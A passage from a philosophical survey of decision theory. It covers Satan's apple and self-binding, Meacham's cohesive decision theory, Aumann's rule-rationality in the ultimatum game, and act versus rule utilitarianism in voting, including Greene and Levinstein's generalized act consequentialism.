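To make the conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 can't influence the others. Whatever the others do, Eve is better off if he accepts piece 37, and the same is true of every other adviser and his piece. An evidential decision theorist might object that if the advisers think alike, a refusal by adviser 37 is evidence that the others will refuse too. The three philosophers, who are causal decision theorists, reject that reasoning.

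They also reject the suggestion that Eve's choices are each rational but irrational as a series. They argue that a norm for whole series could not move anyone to act, because a person always faces a particular decision at a particular time. Hedden (2013) defends a similar position in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*. He holds that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now, so there is no series of actions that she ought to perform. One of his examples, adapted from Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who commits $50,000 to left-wing causes at 20 and gives the same amount to right-wing causes at 60, when his politics have changed. At both ages he would rather give nothing than have the two gifts cancel out, but Hedden doesn't think this shows that the nobleman's preferences are irrational.

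Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". If she could bind herself at the start to taking a million pieces, she would stay in Eden and get nearly all of the apple.

The puzzle also affects arguments that use sure losses to show that an agent is irrational. Each extra piece is an improvement, but taking them all leaves Eve worse off than when she started, much as if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Bartha and colleagues point out that someone could exploit her through a series of trades, although her preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that such arguments are invalid if neither binding nor a better account of her deliberation solves the puzzle. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude more narrowly that these arguments have no force when the number of bets is infinite.

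### Extra options and extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". In the first, an agent who can bind herself has additional acts to choose from. For every possible plan, she can perform an act now that has the same outcome as carrying out the plan, so she can skip the intermediate choices. In the second, she has the same acts as anyone else but enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans.

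Only the first kind of binding lets Eve avoid disaster while following the standard theory. If she has a lever that makes her take exactly a million pieces, pulling it is an ordinary act with a very good result, and the theory permits it. Willpower doesn't add any acts to her options. If she plans only what the theory recommends at each point, she will plan to take every piece, and her willpower will help her do so. If she instead plans to stop after a million pieces and succeeds, she refuses a piece that the theory requires her to take. Like McClennen's resolute agent, she does better by departing from the theory.

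Eve's willpower would also have to be perfect, a point that Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. Suppose she plans to refuse every remaining piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each offer. Over an endless series of offers, she will give in infinitely often with probability 1, and so lose Eden. A commitment that leaves such chances open is therefore no better than a resolution.

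### The Binding Principle

According to what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne never state the principle, but they confirmed to Meacham that it expresses their view. Under this principle, Eve's case wouldn't count against the standard theory, but the principle would also affect other disputes.

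In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT usually end up richer than followers of CDT, and EDT's defenders count this in its favour. Causal decision theorists answer with cases in which EDT does badly. In an example by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox every time, for an expected loss of $7 over the series. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

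Under the Binding Principle, this example doesn't count against EDT, because a gambler who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions. But binding doesn't always help a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made his prediction before she was born, nothing she does can influence it, so she still takes both boxes. The principle therefore strengthens an argument against CDT, the theory that the principle's proponents accept.

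The Binding Principle also helps CDT in another dispute. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet him there. Whichever city the man decides on, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other. Suppose he starts in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour from each. Nightfall is five hours away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. If he follows CDT, he turns round whenever he becomes confident about where he is heading, and wastes four hours. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, so by the Binding Principle CDT is not at fault.

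The principle also affects whether a theory should recommend itself. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, the way its followers behave is among the best ways to behave. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or break the theory's rules. Even so, CDT fails this test in Eve's case, because by CDT's standards she would do better to follow a theory that made her stop after 100 pieces. EDT fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Both theories pass if only agents who can bind themselves count.

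Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. Someone who takes Joyce's view doesn't need the Binding Principle to excuse this failure.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham compares the principle with a defence of CDT that relies on mixed acts, in which the agent lets a chance device such as a coin decide. If the man on his way to meet Death has a coin whose result Death can't predict, he can use it to choose a city and raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50 per cent. A causal decision theorist might dismiss CDT's difficulties here because they arise only for people without such a device. Meacham answers that a man with the coin faces a different problem, with more options and much better prospects.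 Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks a theory may therefore give bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

The same is true of binding. If Eve had a lever that committed her to a million pieces, she would be in a different situation, and doing well there wouldn't excuse what the standard theory recommends when she has no lever. Greene agrees, and adds that a theorist who cares only about the effects of single acts has no puzzle to solve. Each acceptance is, by design, the most effective act available, so such a theorist should grant that effective acts can lead to disaster. This seems a more consistent defence of act evaluation than appealing to options Eve doesn't have.

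Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which Eve's expulsion would not count against any particular theory if no theory could keep her out of trouble without binding. But he describes a theory that can.

### What she would have wanted to be bound to do

In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent performs the act that she would have bound herself to perform if she had been able to. She ranks policies by

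CoEU(f) = Σ P₀(w : f) × u₀(w)

Here *P₀(w : f)* is her initial probability for outcome *w* on the supposition that she follows policy *f*, and *u₀(w)* is her initial utility for *w*. The colon leaves open whether the supposition is causal, as in CDT, or evidential, as in EDT. The theory doesn't require her to have willpower, foresight or an actual plan. Like a follower of UDT, she still acts on what she has learned.

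The theory also avoids the objection to norms for whole series, because it evaluates single acts, though by way of a policy. But it gives Eve limited help, because she has no best policy. Many policies are good enough, and for every piece Satan offers, some of them have her accept it and stop soon afterwards. She could therefore follow some good enough policy at each step, accept every piece, and lose Eden. Meacham notes that cohesive decision theory permits her to stop, while the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop if she has planned to. An actual plan would help Eve because it selects one stopping point from infinitely many that are almost equally good.

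### Where the ranking starts

Meacham has to explain what the initial probabilities are. He prefers ur-priors, the degrees of belief the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. The alternative is to use the first degrees of belief she ever had, but it seems arbitrary to rely on those rather than her latest ones. Philosophers disagree about whether ur-priors are the same for everyone.

Greene doubts that ur-priors are definite enough. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes his prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. On the causal reading, a policy of taking one box loses the agent $1,000 in any case, and it can bring her $1,000,000 only if she starts from a point before the prediction. If the predictor is almost perfect, she should therefore adopt the policy only if her initial probability of being before that point is more than about 0.001. But it is hard to say what probability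 someone with no evidence should give to being at any particular date. On the evidential reading, the date doesn't matter, but Greene objects that the theory then gives bad advice in medical cases. If a lesion caused both smoking and cancer, it would recommend giving up smoking, although giving up would not protect anyone from cancer.

Barnett complains that Meacham says little about why initial beliefs should guide a present choice. Barnett thinks problems with predictors require the agent to reason from an earlier time, not from less evidence, and his own theory uses her current beliefs. Meacham answers that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" means what the standard theory recommends. Meacham thinks cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively right.

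Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Cohesive decision theory ranks policies on the supposition that she will follow them. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going.

Supporters of updateless decision theory also disagree about the starting point. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, some would start from before the agent existed, using only what pure reason can establish. Any mistakes in her starting beliefs would then matter much more. Eve's problem avoids this difficulty because she knows the outcome of every plan. As long as her starting beliefs give the problem some chance of arising, she will rank refusing the whole apple above eating all of it.

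## The ultimatum game: rules of thumb that are best on average

Eve knows the outcome of every plan and can decide about each piece of apple separately. People usually have neither advantage. Working out the best act takes time, and the rules people follow often cover situations that differ in important ways. The best rule an agent can use may therefore require an act that has a downside and no benefit for her. In the example of the hospital with only two simple rules, that act was treating the patients who tested negative. The economist Robert Aumann thinks this happens in the ultimatum game, one of the best-known experiments in economics.

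### Refusing free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They sit in separate rooms, don't know each other and play only once.

Suppose the sum is 100 marks and the proposer offers 20. The responder can accept the 20 marks or refuse and get nothing. Refusing can't bring him a better offer, because there is no second round, and it can't earn him a reputation for toughness, because nobody knows who he is. If he cares only about his own money, he should accept any positive offer. A proposer who expects this, and who also cares only about her own money, will offer as little as she can.

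People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma at least increase the two players' total payoff. A responder who refuses an offer destroys the whole sum, or "burns money", as Güth and Kocher (2013) put it in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*.

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) tried the game with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk summarises the results in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 offers averaged 37 per cent of the sum, and the most common offer, which seven proposers made, was an equal split. When people played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

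Economists have since run the game in thousands of variations. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept, while offers well below 20 per cent nearly always fail. In a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, the average offer was 40 per cent and the refusal rate was 16 per cent. Those experiments followed different procedures, but Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, analysed 2,000 classroom experiments with a standard design, which produced about 20,000 observations of bargaining and trading. They found that responders accepted equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal offers.

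The proposers may simply be prudent. Responders refuse low offers so often that a proposer makes the most money by offering 40 to 50 per cent. The refusals are harder to explain, and Güth and Kocher think mistakes and confusion cannot account for them.

### Aumann's rule-rationality

In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann (2008) explains the refusals by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person follows rules that do best on average across the situations where she applies them, although they sometimes lead to a bad choice.

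Aumann bases this distinction on the one between act and rule utilitarianism. His example is Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who reasons that society would be better off if he killed an old moneylender and put her money to good use. Aumann thinks Raskolnikov should ask which rule about murder would benefit society, not whether this particular murder would. Rule-rationality has the same structure, except that the agent's own welfare replaces society's.

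The responder's rule, in Aumann's words, is "don't let people kick you in the stomach". Outside the laboratory, a person who accepts an insulting offer soon becomes known as someone who will take another. Evolution has therefore given people pride and a desire for revenge, which lead them to refuse without calculating. These feelings also operate in an anonymous experiment, where refusing gains the responder nothing.

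Aumann tells a similar story about bees. In an unpublished experiment from about 1985, the entomologist Andreas Bertsch released young bees among artificial flowers and put nectar only in the blue ones. After a few weeks he moved the nectar to the yellow flowers. The bees kept returning to the blue flowers until they starved. According to Aumann, bees can learn which flowers to visit only when they are young. This works well in nature, where flowers that give nectar one week usually give it the next, but bees had no opportunity to evolve a response to a change like Bertsch's.

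People also adopt some rules deliberately. Aumann fastens his seat belt even to drive round the block at 10 kilometres an hour, because he could make the trip three times while working out whether to bother. His colleague Reinhard Selten always carried an umbrella, and Aumann once saw him with it in the Negev desert in summer.

By Aumann's definition, good rules maximise utility "usually, on average or in total", but the rule that usually does best may not have the best average. Suppose one rule does better than another by 1 in nine cases out of ten and worse by 20 in the tenth. It does better most of the time, but over the ten cases it is worse by 11. In his later slides, *Rule Rationality* (2017), Aumann calls a rule optimal when no other gives a better result in most situations. An agent who maximises expected utility would instead choose the rule with the best average.

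### Saving the effort of telling situations apart

A rule is coarse if it assigns the same act to different situations. To see when a coarse rule is worth having, suppose a responder often gets offers of 20. In 95 per cent of cases, other people learn what he did, and refusing brings him better offers later, worth 50 in all. In the other 5 per cent, the offer is anonymous and refusing brings him nothing.

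| Rule | Public offer | Anonymous offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Refuse unless anonymous | 50 | 20 | 48.5 |

If he can recognise an anonymous offer without effort, the third rule is best, and it requires the best act in every case. Rule evaluation then collapses into act evaluation, as it did in the medical test. But the third rule is better than "always refuse" by only 1 per offer. If the time and attention needed to check whether an offer is anonymous outweigh that gain, he should refuse every time without checking.

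An act evaluator can accept this calculation. Checking is itself an act, and if the effort outweighs the likely benefit, the best act is not to check. Aumann's seat belt fits this description, but the refusals in the experiment don't, because the experimenter has already told the responder that the game is anonymous, so he has nothing to check.

### Gaining from a rule that others can see

Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, agree that saving thought is probably the main advantage of coarse rules, but they study a different one. Someone who follows a coarse rule may be treated better by opponents who know she follows it. For example, a seller who refuses on principle to bargain may get the advertised price because buyers believe haggling is useless.

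In Heller and Winter's model, two players face a game drawn at random from a known set. Each player first chooses which games to treat alike, and must then act the same way in all the games she has grouped together. Each sees the other's grouping before acting. Heller and Winter expect more successful groupings to spread through imitation or natural selection, and don't suppose that people choose them consciously.

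One of their examples has two equally likely games, which we can describe as a problem of trust. Ann can cooperate with Ben or exploit him in one of two ways, each suited to only one of the games. Ben can trust her or protect himself. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| Ann's act | Ben trusts her | Ben protects himself |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
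| Exploits him in the way that suits the game | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Exploits him in the way that suits the other game | 7, 0 | −2, 1 |

If Ann distinguishes the games, exploiting Ben in the way that suits each game is best for her whatever he does, so he protects himself and they get 1 each. If she treats the games alike, either way of exploiting him suits the game only half the time. When he trusts her, she then gets 8.5 on average by exploiting him and 9 by cooperating. When he protects himself, she gets −0.5 on average by exploiting him and 0 by cooperating. So she cooperates, he trusts her, and they get 9 each. Ann gets 8 more by ignoring the difference between the games, even though noticing it would take no effort.

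The doctor could never have gained by ignoring a free test result, because her patients did not respond to how she used it. But Ben responds to how Ann groups the games, as the driver in the desert responded to the hitchhiker's disposition.

Ann would do just as well if she could make a binding promise to cooperate before Ben chose. Heller and Winter show that this connection is general. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone. They call a game Stackelberg-stable if it has an equilibrium that neither player could improve on by publicly committing to a strategy in advance. If every game in the set is stable, the players can distinguish all of them and play an equilibrium in each, with no reason to group them differently. But any unstable game can be combined with stable ones so that at least one player would gain by ignoring some difference between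 the games.

Games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss are stable, and Heller and Winter note that people in experiments play them much as standard theory predicts. Coarse rules should matter more in bargaining, where committing first often helps.

The advantage depends on Ben's chance of noticing how Ann groups the games. If she secretly starts to distinguish them, she gains 1 when he doesn't notice and loses 8 when he does. So she does better to keep treating them alike if he would notice more than one time in nine. If he could never notice, she would always distinguish them.

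Heller and Winter also apply the model to the ultimatum game, with less success. They suppose that half of all negotiations over a dollar have a single round, while in the other half a responder who refuses can make a final offer. If he distinguishes the two kinds, he gets nothing in the first and the whole dollar in the second. If he treats them alike, he can refuse any first offer below 50 cents, and the proposer offers him 50 cents in both. This looks like the behaviour in the experiments, but it gives him the same average, 50 cents, as distinguishing them would. If he could secretly make an exception, he would accept 50 cents in the single-round game and hold out for the dollar in the longer one, for an average of 75 cents. Heller and Winter acknowledge that the equilibrium in which he treats the games alike disappears if there is any chance that the proposer will not notice him distinguishing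 them.

So the model shows how a coarse rule can benefit those who follow it, but it gives only weak support to Aumann's account of the refusals. Rtischev (2012) raises a related difficulty in *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality*. If revealing their own preferences and reading other people's reduces people's payoffs even slightly, a population of only rule-rational people is not in equilibrium, while a population of only act-rational people is.

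The model works better for a shop chain that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor who enters costs the chain money, so it has no reason to fight the last one. Working backward, the chain concludes that it should not fight any of them, and competitors who know this will enter. But if its policy is to fight every entrant, however many remain, competitors stay out. The chain then gains nothing by secretly treating late entrants differently from early ones, because nobody enters.

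### Which situations are alike?

How well a rule does on average depends on which situations we average over. In the table of offers, "always refuse" is better than "always accept" when fewer than 60 per cent of offers are anonymous. Refusing may be best on average across all the low offers a person gets in life, but accepting is best across offers in anonymous experiments. The responder faces the same choice in both cases, and Aumann's definition doesn't specify which calculation to use.

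This may make the theory too easy to satisfy, because almost any foolish act resembles acts that do well in some group of situations. For example, carrying an umbrella is sensible for Selten on average over all his days in Germany, but not over his days in the Negev.

Aumann answers that evolution and learning determine the groups, so the relevant average is over the situations that people or bees have commonly met. That makes the claim testable in principle, because someone could find out how common anonymous offers have been. But people's rules also vary with culture. Heller and Winter cite a comparison of four countries in which responders in Israel and Japan accepted substantially lower offers than those in Slovenia and the United States. A desire for revenge that all humans inherited would not explain the difference, so people must learn at least part of the rule locally.

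Players also seem to distinguish more situations than the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach" does. When experimenters auctioned the roles and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits almost disappeared and offers were around a third of the sum. The meta-analysis found that responders refuse less often when more money is at stake. Aumann describes the 1982 experiment as though the players were dividing 100 marks, so that refusing a fifth cost 20 marks, but with the actual sums it cost at most 2.

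Heller and Winter let a modeller limit which situations a player can group together, because some differences are too obvious to ignore and because cultures encourage some groupings and discourage others. These limits can determine the result. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 1 to their sellers, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to buyers, who can't tell good cars from bad. If sellers know exactly what their cars are worth, none are sold, because a seller's willingness to accept a price shows that the car is probably worth less. But suppose a seller treats all cars worth between 0.5 and 1 as alike, and buyers know this. He can then offer every car at 0.75, and buyers will accept.

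Nozick's *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) comes closer to explaining how wide a group should be. Nozick notes that the maxim "treat like cases alike" does not specify which likenesses matter. Someone who goes to the cinema two weeks in a row need not choose both films on the same basis. He suggests that principles, like scientific laws, should not mention particular people or dates. This excludes "refuse low offers, except today" but permits "refuse low offers unless the game is anonymous and happens only once", which mentions neither.

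Nozick is mainly interested in what a principle does for the person who adopts it. A dieter who follows the principle "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all of them. Eating one snack would do her little harm, but if she eats it, she has no reason to expect she will refuse the next. To make an exception, she needs a new principle that allows this snack and excludes later ones, and it will help her only if she has good reason to think she will keep it. "Only after a hard day" would probably fail, because she will have many hard days and can persuade herself she has had others.

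By this test, a group should be wide enough that the agent can't easily persuade herself that her case falls outside it. The exception for anonymous games does well because these games are rare and easy to recognise, and a responder is unlikely to mistake an offer from his employer for one.

A principle meant to reassure other people may have to be coarser still. Nozick points out that they cannot check whether someone is following a principle that depends on subtle details. He mentions an argument that auditors should follow established rules, even when other methods would reveal more about a firm's finances, because outsiders can then verify that the auditors have done their job. If a rule only has to help an agent save effort or resist temptation, it can therefore include any exception she can apply reliably herself, but if it has to influence others, it can include only exceptions they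 can check.

### Knowing that this round is an exception

Aumann says that rule-rationality has "no normative implications" and that he would advise a student in the experiment to take the 20 marks, although he might not take them himself. He thinks it would be foolish to follow a rule when a better act is available, except in cases like the seat belt, where working out the best act is too much trouble.

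For Aumann, rule-rationality describes how people behave, and act evaluation remains the standard for judging them. A responder who knows that the game is anonymous and refuses anyway is like Smart's navigator, who has done the full calculation and still steers by the almanac. In *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, Aumann (2025) still uses rule-rationality to explain why people's rules work badly in contrived situations.

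Nozick's account suggests that the responder may have a reason to refuse even so, because breaking a principle once can make a person more likely to break it again. In the earlier example, the responder gains 20 by accepting an anonymous offer and loses 30 whenever he gives in to a public one. Refusing would therefore be worthwhile only if every three acceptances caused, on average, more than two later lapses. That seems unlikely when the exception is so easy to recognise. In any case, the later lapses would be effects of accepting, so an act evaluator would already have counted them.

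A responder may also refuse because he would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer. Economists have built many models in which people care how their own payoff compares with other people's. If the responder cares enough about this, refusing is his best act. Aumann wants to explain where pride and revenge came from rather than take them for granted. But the two explanations are compatible. Evolution may have given people pride because proud people did better on average. A proud person may then refuse because that is what he most wants to do, and refusing can maximise his utility even though it loses him money.

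Ann's position is harder for an act evaluator to dismiss, because she gains from her rule each time Ben responds to it. Heller and Winter say that a player can treat two games alike while knowing that they differ. If Ann knows which game she is in and Ben has already decided to trust her, exploiting him would give her 10 instead of 9. In the model she cannot do this, because she has to act the same way in both games. Without that restriction, she is in the same position as the hitchhiker who has arrived home but has not yet paid.

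## Voting: rules for many people and rules for one

Ben responds to the way Ann groups her games, and the driver responds to the hitchhiker's face. In a large election, nobody responds to a single voter, and her vote will almost certainly not change the result. But if all the supporters of a measure stay home for that reason, it fails. A rule that helps them has to cover many people, so voting raises for decision theory the same problem that rule utilitarians have tried to solve in ethics.

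Suppose 1,000 people favour a measure, which passes if at least 800 of them vote for it. Passing is worth 100 to each of them, voting costs each voter 1, and they can't communicate. They are utilitarians, so each counts the gains and losses of all 1,000 equally. They might all follow one of these rules:

| Shared rule | Chance of passing | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|
| No one votes | 0 | 0 |
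| Everyone votes | 1 | 99 |
| Each votes with probability 0.85 | 0.99999 | 99.15 |

The third rule is slightly better than the second because it spares about 150 people the trip, and the risk that fewer than 800 turn up is only about 1 in 120,000.

An act utilitarian takes the other 999 choices as given and asks what her own vote would add. If exactly 799 others vote, hers is decisive and adds 100,000 − 1. Otherwise it just costs 1. So if no one else is going to vote, she should stay home. When all 1,000 people expect this of one another, nobody votes and the measure fails, yet nobody has acted wrongly by the act-utilitarian standard. (She should also stay home if everyone else is sure to vote, so "everyone votes" isn't stable either.)

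If she is unsure how many others will vote, she should vote when her chance of being decisive is more than 1 in 100,000. When each of the others votes with probability 0.85, the chance that exactly 799 of them do is about 1 in 280,000, so she should stay home. If they vote with probability 0.847, it is about 1 in 100,000, and she is indifferent. That is also the best probability for everyone to share. Let *P(p)* be the chance that the measure passes when everyone votes with probability *p*, and *d(p)* each person's chance of being decisive. The total value is

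V(p) = 100,000 × P(p) − 1,000p

A small increase in *p* raises *P(p)* at the rate 1,000 × *d(p)*, so the slope of *V* is

1,000 × [100,000 × d(p) − 1]

The expression in brackets is the value an act utilitarian assigns to her own vote. At the best shared probability the slope is zero, so this value is zero too.

The absent-minded driver was indifferent at his best plan for the same reason. As in his case, a bad rule can also pass this test. The worst probability for everyone to share is about 0.746, and it also leaves an act utilitarian indifferent. At that probability, about three quarters of the people make the trip, the measure nearly always fails, and the average value is −0.74.

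The best result is for exactly 800 people to vote, which is worth 99.2 each on average. The supporters can't guarantee this by all voting with the same probability. But if they had membership numbers from 1 to 1,000, they could all follow the rule "vote if your number is 800 or lower". An act utilitarian who expected the others to follow this rule would follow it too, because each of the 800 votes would be decisive and any further vote would be wasted. Like the driver, the voters benefit from chance only because they have no such way to tell their positions apart.

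### Harsanyi's two constraints

The economist John Harsanyi thought that rule utilitarianism solves problems of this kind. Brandt and Lyons had tried to show that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent, and Harsanyi (1977) replied in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* with a formal model of the two theories.

In the model, each person chooses a policy, which Harsanyi calls a strategy. Harsanyi explains that both act and rule utilitarians maximise total utility, but under different constraints. An act utilitarian treats everyone else's strategy as fixed. A rule utilitarian chooses a single strategy for all rule utilitarians to follow, and treats as fixed only the strategies of people who aren't rule utilitarians.

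In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 people support a measure and 800 oppose it. An act utilitarian will bother to vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, which is very unlikely, so Harsanyi predicts that most supporters will stay home and the measure will fail. If rule utilitarians may not randomise, they have only two strategies to compare. Either all of them vote or none do, and the first is better.

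In *Consequentialism and voting*, Schwarz objects that Harsanyi makes act utilitarians too reluctant to vote. In another of Harsanyi's examples, a measure passes only if all 1,000 supporters vote, and Harsanyi says an act utilitarian will vote only if she is reasonably sure that all the others will. Schwarz supposes that passing the measure adds 2,000 to total utility and that each vote subtracts 1. A decisive vote adds a net 1,999 and a wasted one loses 1, so she should vote if the chance that all the others will is at least 1 in 2,000.

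A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out another way act utilitarians can fail. If each votes with a probability of about 99.2 per cent, the chance that all the others vote is 1 in 2,000, and everyone is indifferent between voting and not voting. Nearly everybody then votes, but the measure nearly always fails, and the group loses about 991 on average. Schwarz is tempted to say that ideal act utilitarians who know they are all alike must aim for the best stable outcome, but he admits that standard decision theory doesn't require this. Harsanyi therefore seems to exaggerate how easily act utilitarians fail, but he is right that their theory doesn't rule out failure.

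Harsanyi thought rule utilitarianism had a more important advantage in its effect on expectations and incentives. If the best rules let people break promises for small gains, as in Ross's case, he thought everyone would know, because in principle anybody can work out which rules are best. People would then make fewer plans that depended on promises. This resembles the cases with predictors, where someone responds to the agent's policy before she acts on it.

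There is some evidence that real voters behave as Harsanyi's theory suggests. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* applies a model based partly on his work to referendums on alcohol sales in Texas. The model fits the turnout figures well, and better than a simple model in which people vote to express their views. This supports the theory as a description of voters, but it doesn't show that an individual has a reason to follow the group's best rule.

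### "What if everyone did that?"

People often criticise someone who doesn't vote by asking what would happen if everyone did that. In the 1950s the philosopher Marcus Singer built an argument on this question, saying that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein (2020) think that rule consequentialism owes much of its appeal to the "what if everyone did that?" question but no longer answers it.

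They first object that it is arbitrary to rank codes by their value at 90 per cent acceptance, as Hooker does, following Brandt. Michael Ridge, another rule consequentialist, says the number seems to have been chosen without a reason, and Hooker has admitted that he is unsure what counts as an overwhelming majority.

Ridge proposes averaging a code's value over every level of acceptance. Holly Smith asks why levels that will never occur should count, and suggests using the level at which each code does best. We can see how much the choice matters by applying all three methods to the rule "vote", first when the measure needs 800 votes and then when it needs 950. (Real rule consequentialists would evaluate a whole code, not a rule for a single vote.)

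| How we evaluate the rule "vote" | 800 votes needed | 950 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| At 90 per cent acceptance | 99.1 | −0.9 |
| Average over levels from 1 to 100 per cent | 20.5 | 5.5 |
| At its best level | 99.2 | 99.05 |

Staying home is worth 0, so all three methods favour voting when the measure needs 800 votes to pass. When it needs 950, the 90 per cent method favours staying home, because 900 people would vote and the measure would still fail.

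Dale Miller avoids choosing a level by asking which code it would be best to teach everyone. Greene and Levinstein reply that someone who wonders whether to vote wants to know what it would take to do her part now, not what to teach the next generation. Teaching also makes rules slow to change. Suppose a rule lets visitors take pebbles home from a beach because few people go there. Two generations later the beach is crowded, and visitors who grew up with the rule ruin the beach by following it. A rule with more conditions would prevent this but would be harder to teach.

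### Keeping acts and changing the decision theory

Greene and Levinstein conclude that consequentialists should keep evaluating acts but calculate their expected value differently. They compare this to how expected utility theory replaced rough maxims about risk, such as "choose the act that will probably turn out best".

CDT can't capture Singer's question. Suppose Aomame and her psychological twin play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. They get $5 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Aomame can't influence her twin, so under CDT she should defect. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1 each.

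EDT recommends cooperating, but it also counts correlations that have nothing to do with doing one's part. Molly thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold, but also that voters will probably elect Stephen only if an economic depression is already inevitable. Her vote for him would be evidence that people like her are voting for him too, and therefore that a depression is coming. EDT could recommend staying home for that reason, although her vote can't cause a depression. EDT also gives her no reason to vote once she is certain that Stephen's other supporters will, because her choice is then no longer evidence about theirs. People who ask Singer's question usually think she should still do her part.

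Greene and Levinstein propose generalized act consequentialism, which uses FDT instead. On this theory, an act is right if it has the best expected consequences, supposing that everyone with a sufficiently similar decision procedure would make the same choice. Aomame cooperates and Molly votes. Molly ignores the depression because it doesn't depend on how she or anyone like her decides.

Another of their examples is Jimmy, who likes a cola whose maker runs a mine that poisons people nearby. The company would close the mine only if a large boycott made it unprofitable. If Jimmy considers only the effects of his own purchase, he may as well buy a can. If he considers the effects of everyone who reasons as he does making the same choice, he should refuse, provided there are enough of them.

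The theory also lets people respond quickly to new information, without first being taught a new rule. A visitor may take a pebble while she believes that few people like her will want one, but should stop when she learns that many do.

It is less clear that the theory evaluates only acts. In one example, Umberto is deciding whether to have children and thinks about half the population decides as he does. If more than a third of those people have children, an environmental catastrophe will follow. Greene and Levinstein say the theory should recommend that he have children only if his desire for them is among the strongest third.

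But if the theory evaluated Umberto's choice while holding fixed what people with stronger or weaker desires do, it would also approve an arrangement in which the third with the weakest desires have children and everyone else refrains. To rank the first arrangement higher, the theory has to compare functions from desires to acts, which are effectively rules. Greene and Levinstein mention a version of FDT that ranks such functions, and say that some coordination problems require it.

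### Who counts as similar

Real people seldom use exactly the same decision procedure, so the theory needs a measure of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. Greene and Levinstein let this measure range from including only exact copies of the agent to including every decision maker. They suggest that moral philosophers choose the measure that best fits their moral convictions, and they accept that the choice will depend partly on "the verdicts one wants the theory to deliver".

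This seems to bring back the arbitrariness they criticise in Hooker. Suppose that, in the vote that needs 800 supporters, anyone who isn't similar to the agent will stay home. If she counts 799 others as similar, she compares 800 votes with none, and voting is worth 99,200 in total. If she counts only 798, voting is worth −799. Whether she ought to vote can therefore depend on whether one borderline person is similar enough. If she is unsure who is similar, the change will be more gradual, but the answer will still depend on how similarity is measured.

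Greene and Levinstein regard the freedom to adjust it as an advantage, because "everyone" is ambiguous. Molly may mean Stephen's supporters or all voters. That is a fair point about the question, but Hooker could equally defend 90 per cent as the figure that best fits our convictions.

They could instead let the facts determine who is similar. Suppose Aomame's opponent is Randolf, who follows FDT with probability *q* and then chooses as she does, but otherwise follows CDT and defects. Cooperating is worth 5*q* to her and defecting 1, so she should cooperate if *q* is more than 1/5. If she overestimates *q*, she will lose money. A moral philosopher who used the same standard could not choose how many people Molly's decision represents. If few voters reason as she does, she would have no duty to vote. Greene and Levinstein accept the corresponding result for Jimmy, who may buy the cola if hardly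 anyone is similar to him.

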